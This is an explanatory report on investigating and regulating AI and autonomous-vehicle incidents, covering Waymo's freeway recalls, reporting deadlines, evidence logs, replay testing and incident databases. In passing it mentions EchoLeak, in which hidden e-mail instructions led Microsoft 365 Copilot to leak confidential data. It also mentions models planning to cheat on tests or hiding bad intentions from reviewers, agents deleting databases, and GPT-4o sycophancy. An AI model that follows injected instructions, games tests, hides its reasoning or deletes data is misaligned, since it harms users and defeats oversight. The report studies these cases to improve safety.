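Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes the events of the spring. It attributes the cars' entry into construction zones to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them more weight and made a car slow down when it might be in one. Waymo also improved its information about planned closures and made more remote assistance available to cars that still entered construction zones.

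Waymo says it began returning to freeways on 25 June, before all its cars had the update. Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280*, reports that the cars returned to freeways in California and Arizona in late July and early August. The earlier date may refer to driving without paying passengers.

The autumn entries began about two months later. On 6 November, Waymo updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the second recall filing, quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days later, three cars drove into coned-off lanes. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* evidently describes the same three cars, reporting that they entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame.

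Rivers (2026) writes in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the encounter with the police happened a day later. Highway patrol cars were carrying out a "traffic break", weaving slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that they do this so crews can clear debris or an accident ahead. The Waymo tried to overtake and briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked it.

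The DMV restricted both of Waymo's permits, for commercial service and driverless testing. It called the freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" and pointed out that the entries had recurred despite the restrictions and repairs after 18 May. Waymo could continue service on ordinary streets. It plans to keep testing on highways with a trained specialist in the car, according to Paoletto (2026), *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*.

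*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that, before its cars can return to the freeways, Waymo must provide evidence that they can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations they are designed to handle. The DMV will review Waymo's corrections and will keep the restriction if it finds them inadequate.

Waymo replied that the Highway 101 entries had caused no injuries or collisions, that it was working with the DMV to resume freeway driving, and that it was still providing over half a million trips a week on surface streets. Its own pause went further than California's order and covered all its US freeway driving, which it had allowed in five of its 13 operating areas, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving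 cars*.

One of the two November recalls covers closed freeway lanes. It applies to Waymo's fifth-generation system and the newer sixth-generation one, and the remedy for now is to stay off freeways. The other covers junctions where a police officer directs traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that this second repair was finished on 6 November, before Waymo filed the recall.

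### Restricting one kind of road or suspending the service

California's order stopped only the kind of driving that had gone wrong, which has a lot in its favour. A car at 65 mph has nearly seven times the kinetic energy of the same car at 25 mph, and the people at risk in a freeway construction zone are workers on foot.

A full suspension could also cause accidents, because most passengers would travel in cars driven by people instead. Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Suppose, for illustration, that human drivers have two serious crashes per ten million miles, and that they would replace all of the roughly 4 million miles the fleet drove each week in early 2026. They would have 0.8 serious crashes a week, compared with 0.04 for Waymo, so a suspension would cause about three extra serious crashes a month. This estimate depends heavily on the company's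 own figure. If its cars were only 20% safer, a suspension would cause about two extra serious crashes every three months.

The argument for suspending all service is that the same software drives on every road. City streets also have cones, closed lanes and police officers. The recall over hand signals concerns streets, not freeways, and the school-bus problem is similar. In November, NHTSA began looking into whether the 2025 school-bus update had failed, because most of the recorded violations came after Waymo said it had installed the repair, according to Claims Journal. Waymo's repairs have twice come into question, which weakens its case for continuing to drive while it works on the next one.

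The narrow restriction still looks right on this evidence. Nobody was hurt in the freeway entries, and the DMV could act within two days partly because it was asking for so little. But the DMV should also ask for evidence about cones and officers on city streets, where the cars are still driving. Full suspension makes more sense when a fault can't be confined to one kind of road, or when the authority no longer trusts what the company tells it. California cited both safety and misrepresentation when it suspended Cruise's driverless permits in 2023.

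### Whether an early report is worth having

Companies and some safety researchers complain that early reports contain very little. Waymo's recall filings support this. The 17 June version described the remedy only vaguely, as one that "will enhance Waymo AVs performance in and around freeway construction zones". It also described deployment as still to come, although Waymo later said the update had begun on 16 June. Waymo provided the useful details in an amended version on 2 July. In the flooding case, NHTSA had to demand an amended report because the first did not describe the final remedy.

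Early reports can also be wrong or incomplete, as the first statements from PocketOS and Hugging Face were. Writing to a regulator takes staff away from repairs.

The regulator can order a restriction without knowing the cause. Between 1 October and 9 November, Waymo's cars entered closed lanes in 11 reported cases, or about one every 3.6 days. At that pace, about four more entries could happen before a 15-day deadline for reporting the first, and about one more before a 72-hour deadline.

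The recall rules are even slower. Waymo's first recall report is dated 12 June, according to NHTSA. That was four working days after the safety board's decision, which met the deadline, but 62 days after the first entry in Phoenix. The delay mattered less than it might have because Waymo had voluntarily restricted freeway driving in the meantime. A less careful company could have kept driving for those two months without missing the recall deadline.

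Two reports would serve both purposes better than one. The first could be due within a day or so and contain only what the company can establish quickly: what happened and where, how many systems share the software, whether they are still running, and what the company has stopped. The second, a few weeks later, would cover the cause and the repair and correct any mistakes in the first. The AI Act allows this by accepting an incomplete first report. NHTSA's order similarly required a report after one day and an update after ten, until the agency replaced them with a single five-day deadline for serious crashes.

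Regulators have to specify what the first report must cover, because a company can otherwise leave out the most important fact. Cruise's early crash reports to NHTSA omitted that its car had dragged a pedestrian, and the company later agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. Other companies also need to see the reports to learn from them. California exempts individual SB 53 reports from public-records requests and will publish only anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027. That may encourage developers to be frank with the state, but a competitor running a similar model could wait up to a year for a warning, and the summary may not contain enough detail to act on.

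## Finding the cause and testing the repair

Responders may erase the evidence of an accident's cause while containing it, and a regulator may want to know that cause within weeks. Restoring a backup overwrites the damaged data, and restarting a program clears its memory. Responders therefore need to copy the evidence before the system is reset. If the harm is still growing, they can first cut off the system's network access or revoke its credentials, which usually leaves the evidence in place.

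### What to save before a reset

| Evidence | What it can show | How it disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, including web pages and files the system read | Whether bad data or a hidden instruction set off the fault | Somebody edits the page or file |
| Outputs and tool calls, with times and replies | What the system did, and in what order | The log reaches the end of its storage period |
| Versions and settings of the model, prompts and tools | What had changed before the fault | A rollback or an update replaces them |
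| Sensor data | What a robot or car could detect | The recorder overwrites its oldest data |
| Operators' actions and messages | Who knew what, and when | People forget, and chat messages expire |

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) also recommends recording the state of each tool, such as the contents of a shopping cart, before, during and after an agent uses it. It says developers should also keep the settings that control how much a model's output varies, because investigators need them to reconstruct the incident.

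Logs often aren't kept long enough. Ezell and colleagues report that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that Anthropic and OpenAI let approved customers opt out of storage entirely. One of the faults in Wu's personal assistant stayed hidden for 60 days, so a 30-day log would no longer have shown how it began. Keeping everything for years would expose users' private data, so Ezell and colleagues propose a short default period, which the developer extends after an incident or when an agent handles risky tasks such as purchases. The logs should also be stored where the agent can't edit them.

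### Recorders in cars, robots and agents

A UN regulation adopted on 24 June 2026, the first international one for fully driverless systems, will require driverless vehicles to carry a recorder (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The recorder stores safety-relevant data and keeps it available for oversight (UN News, 2026).

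A recorder used to investigate accidents involving AI systems or robots has to record more than the event data recorder in an ordinary car, which may hold as little as 30 seconds. The rules for the car device, published on EUR-Lex, leave out the car's location, information about the driver, and the date and time.

While officials were finishing the driverless regulation, one proposal listed on GlobalAutoRegs would have required camera images from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after it. That window would have covered the last seconds in Tempe. In the Cruise accident, however, the pedestrian entered the crosswalk 7.9 seconds before the car hit her, and the car made its final stop 8.8 seconds after the impact. A recorder triggered only by the impact would have missed her first steps and the last 1.8 seconds before the car stopped.

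A longer recording costs more to store. CLEPA's *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026) reports suppliers' concern that the rules could require non-essential data and raise cloud storage costs. But the Cruise case suggests that a few more seconds of images are worth storing.

Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka have proposed an "ethical black box" for robots, modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) describes it as a rugged unit that continuously records sensor readings, motor commands and the robot's internal status, overwriting the oldest data when it is full. A flight recorder typically holds 17 to 25 hours of data. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presents a draft open standard for the device that also covers the robot's control decisions.

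The same group has tried out the process in staged accidents. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes one in which a volunteer wore a powered exoskeleton and acted out an accident. Other volunteers then investigated it by interviewing the wearer and witnesses and comparing their accounts with the black box data. A staged accident can't establish how often such a recorder would reveal the cause of a real one.

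An agent's log consists mostly of text. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) lists what it can include: the model's inputs and outputs, replies from tools, and details such as times and error codes. The log may have to go back much further than a vehicle's recorder does, because an agent can act on a note it saved three weeks earlier. A robot that runs on a language model would need both kinds of record. The recorder could show that the controller ordered the arm to swing, but investigators would need the model's inputs to find out what led to that order.

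### Why the cause is hard to establish

An AI system may behave differently when investigators repeat the same input, and no single investigator can examine parts that belong to different companies.

Ezell and colleagues illustrate the problem with EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Researchers found that an e-mail containing hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data. Nobody outside Microsoft can tell from the public information whether the model failed to distinguish these instructions from the user's, or distinguished them and followed them anyway. Marking outside text more clearly is the repair for the first fault, but it might not fix the second.

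A model's explanation of why it acted is not enough to establish the cause of an accident. The model writes the explanation afterward, based on the conversation in its context, and would probably write an equally fluent one if the real cause were a faulty tool. This applies to the PocketOS agent, which the company's founder said had "confessed in writing" to deleting the database.

The reasoning a model writes before it acts is better evidence, and it has revealed plans to cheat on tests. But Ezell and colleagues cite research in which the written reasoning did not match what determined the answer. They also cite a finding that models can learn to hide bad intentions if developers penalise them for writing those intentions down. Investigators still have to test what the reasoning suggests, though they can use it to decide what to test first.

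### Replaying the failure with one change at a time

Suppose a restaurant chain's ordering agent buys 40 crates of lemons instead of 40 lemons. Earlier that week, the developer released a new model, the chain shortened the agent's prompt, and the supplier's catalogue began listing lemons by the crate.

Engineers load the saved inputs into a sandbox that returns the supplier's recorded replies, so no replay places a real order. They replay the order 200 times exactly as it happened. Then they restore the old version of one part, replay the order another 200 times, put the new version back and do the same with the next part.

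| Version | Wrong orders in 200 runs |
|---|---|
| Everything as on the day | 60 |
| Old model, rest unchanged | 54 |
| Old prompt, rest unchanged | 2 |
| Old catalogue, rest unchanged | 0 |

The new model is not the cause, because a difference between 60 and 54 could easily be chance. The fault occurs only with the new catalogue, and it rarely occurs without the new prompt. The engineers compare the two prompts and find that the short one no longer includes the instruction to check units.

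Repeating the test is essential. With the old model, 146 of the 200 orders were correct, so an engineer who restored it and replayed the order once would have had a 73% chance of seeing a correct order and blaming the new model.

The results also help the engineers choose a repair. Restoring the old prompt still leaves two wrong orders in 200, and the chain doesn't control the supplier's catalogue. A program that converts units and blocks any order ten times the usual size would work whatever the model writes.

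Wang and colleagues used this kind of comparison when they reconstructed the Replit deletion and changed only which database the tests used. But changing one factor can mislead engineers when an error has two independent causes. If either the prompt or the catalogue were enough to cause the error, it would continue after the engineers restored only one of them, and they might wrongly rule out both. They would then have to restore both together to stop the error.

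Engineers are also more likely to find the cause if they start from the faulty version and remove changes. OpenAI suspected that several updates to GPT-4o had each looked beneficial and made the model sycophantic only in combination. Adding each one separately to the old model might never have revealed the fault.

If the agent asks the supplier a new question during a replay, there is no recorded answer, so the engineers have to simulate one. Replays can also miss a very rare fault. A fault that occurs in one run in 1,000 has an 82% chance of not appearing in any of 200 replays.

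### How much testing a repair needs

A repair that passes 200 replays could still fail fairly often. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test:

**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n**

If a repaired system passes n replays without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, or 1.5% after 200 replays. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. A company that wants to allow for one failure needs about 60% more trials for the same bound, and it has to choose that plan before the test starts.

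| Failure rate to rule out | Trials with no failure | Trials with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 475 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,750 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,500 |

Even a good repair can fail such a test. If the repaired agent makes the mistake once in 10,000 orders, it still has about a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 trials. If the engineers then adjust the agent, they must restart the count because they are testing a new version.

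Road testing is impractical for showing that a repair prevents a rare accident. To show that a repaired car would repeat an accident like Cruise's less than once in 100 million miles, a company would need to drive 300 million miles without a repeat. That would take 75 weeks for a fleet driving 4 million miles a week. Developers can instead simulate the dangerous scene thousands of times, but then the result depends on how realistic the simulation is.

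The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Replaying one lemon order 3,000 times provides little evidence about orders for fish. If the engineers run 100 different orders 30 times each, and the fault depends mainly on the order, they effectively have closer to 100 trials than 3,000, so the upper bound is nearer 3% than 0.1%.

Unrealistic trials can hide a fault completely. Suppose all 3,000 test orders use tidy catalogues, but 5% of real orders use messy ones, on which the agent fails one time in five. The real failure rate is then at least 1%, ten times the 0.1% upper bound the test seemed to establish. Testing more orders with tidy catalogues would only make the engineers more confident in the wrong number. They need a sample of real catalogues, preferably with additional messy ones. Road conditions vary far more than catalogues, and Waymo's cars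 entered closed freeway lanes again within months of the repair for construction zones.

### Returning to service in steps

A company can collect some of the missing evidence while returning the system to service, provided it limits the harm at each step. The table gives a possible plan for the restaurant chain, which places 1,000 orders a day.

| Step | Orders the agent places | Move on after | Go back if |
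|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | None | 300 clean runs of the failed order | Any run repeats the fault |
| Shadow running | None, but it proposes every order and staff place their own | 3,000 clean proposals (three days) | Any proposal repeats the fault |
| Small share | 50 a day, with a low spending cap | 300 clean orders (six days) | An order is wrong or the cap blocks one |
| Half | 500 a day | 3,000 clean orders (six days) | An order repeats the fault |
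| Full service | 1,000 a day | – | Live monitoring raises the alarm |

Shadow running tests the agent on today's catalogues without letting it spend money. It can't reveal problems that arise only when the agent acts, such as a supplier rejecting its order, so the chain still needs the small live share.

Going back means returning to the previous step while staff place the affected orders, not reinstalling the version that caused the accident. The chain should write down the criteria before it sees any results, because a manager who wants the agent back can easily explain away one bad order. The person on duty should be able to go back without permission but can wait for a second opinion before moving forward. If the model or prompt changes during these steps, the count starts again.

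A harmless fault wouldn't justify two weeks of such strict testing. For a robot that has injured someone, the shadow running and limited release would have to last much longer. Engineers would also need to count near misses, because it would be unacceptable to wait for a second injury to find out that the repair had failed.

### What shared incident records contain

Other companies can learn from a company's investigation only if they can read it. The best-known public collection of AI incidents is the AI Incident Database, which covers alleged harms and near harms to people, property or the environment. In March 2026 it held 1,366 incidents from 5,499 reports, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026).

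The database has a broad scope, so an engineer looking for failed emergency stops has to search through a lot of other material. In September 2026, its front page included the cases of a police officer who had used a licence-plate system to track a woman and a medical transcription tool that had added false drug use to a patient's record.

Most of that material comes from news reports, which rarely cover technical causes. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) studied 962 incidents in the database and concluded that it falls short of its original aim of helping developers avoid each other's technical mistakes. In 2023, the database's editors began recording public responses from the companies involved, but only 5.8% of new incidents had one. The paper finds the database more useful for studying how companies and society react to harm.

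Companies also disclose little in their reports to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 incidents with these reports and found that the companies involved had disclosed fewer than 2% of the incidents.

More specialised collections have similar gaps. In Kumar and colleagues' registry of agent incidents, the sources for 390 of the 487 records don't establish whether any safeguard worked or failed. The Machine Record's *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm* gives the date of the injury and records that the worker had entered the machine to troubleshoot a laser and closed its interlocked door, but it doesn't explain why the arm moved, which another factory would most need to know.

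### Whether these records prevent repeat accidents

There is no good evidence yet that AI incident databases reduce repeat accidents. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues caution in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) that collecting reports does not in itself reduce risk. The AI Incident Database labels some events as "variants", meaning that they share the causes and harms of an earlier incident (*Automating AI Failure Tracking*, 2025). But the number of variants could rise because of more failures, more systems in use or more news coverage, and the database can't be used to tell these apart.

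Hospitals have much more experience with incident reporting, and their results are discouraging. *How effective are incident reporting systems for improving patient safety?* (Stavropoulou, Doherty and Tosey, 2015) reviewed 43 studies and found that some hospitals had changed their procedures after reports, but found little evidence that patients fared better. One reason may be the volume of reports. England's national system received 612,414 in six months. Another may be that few reports lead to advice. *Handling Features of Patient Safety Incident Reporting Software* cites a study in which only 3% of processed reports included written recommendations for preventing a repeat.

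Disclosure can also put pressure on companies. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research finding that injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. The operators probably had the information already but now had to show it to investors. Disclosure might similarly push AI companies to prevent accidents, but only if they couldn't simply report fewer of them.

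The most encouraging evidence comes from aviation. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) analysed US airlines from 1990 to 2007. It found that airlines improved after their own accidents, other airlines' accidents, and near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses without a clear warning of serious danger. When the agents deleted production tables that turned out to be disposable, they caused the kind of near miss that a company could easily dismiss.

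Airlines also have institutions that AI companies mostly lack. In the United States, the NTSB investigates crashes independently of the airline, the manufacturer and the aviation regulator, and publishes detailed findings. US law bars the agency's conclusions from lawsuits for damages, but lawyers can still use the underlying facts. Pilots and others can report lesser events confidentially to NASA, which does not regulate them. The aviation regulator usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it to NASA within ten days.

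Such an investigation can reveal many sources of risk in an AI accident. Richards and colleagues cite a study by Macrae that identified 24 from public reports on the Tempe crash, including organisational and cultural ones. No equivalent body investigates incidents involving software agents. METR could examine the break-in at Hugging Face only because OpenAI agreed.

Protected reporting would be harder to copy from aviation. A developer's account of a near miss could later be used against it in court. Protection would encourage developers to be candid, but it could also shelter a company that knowingly took a risk, so it should exclude deliberate violations, as the aviation scheme does. Confidential reports also can't show how common a fault is, because nobody knows how many people stay silent.

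Airlines can learn from each other partly because many fly the same aircraft. AI systems differ more and change faster, but many agents share a model or framework. Khan's finding that five frameworks let actions through during a pause mattered to every deployer using them. Incident records that name the exact version of each shared component would let other deployers check whether they have the same fault.
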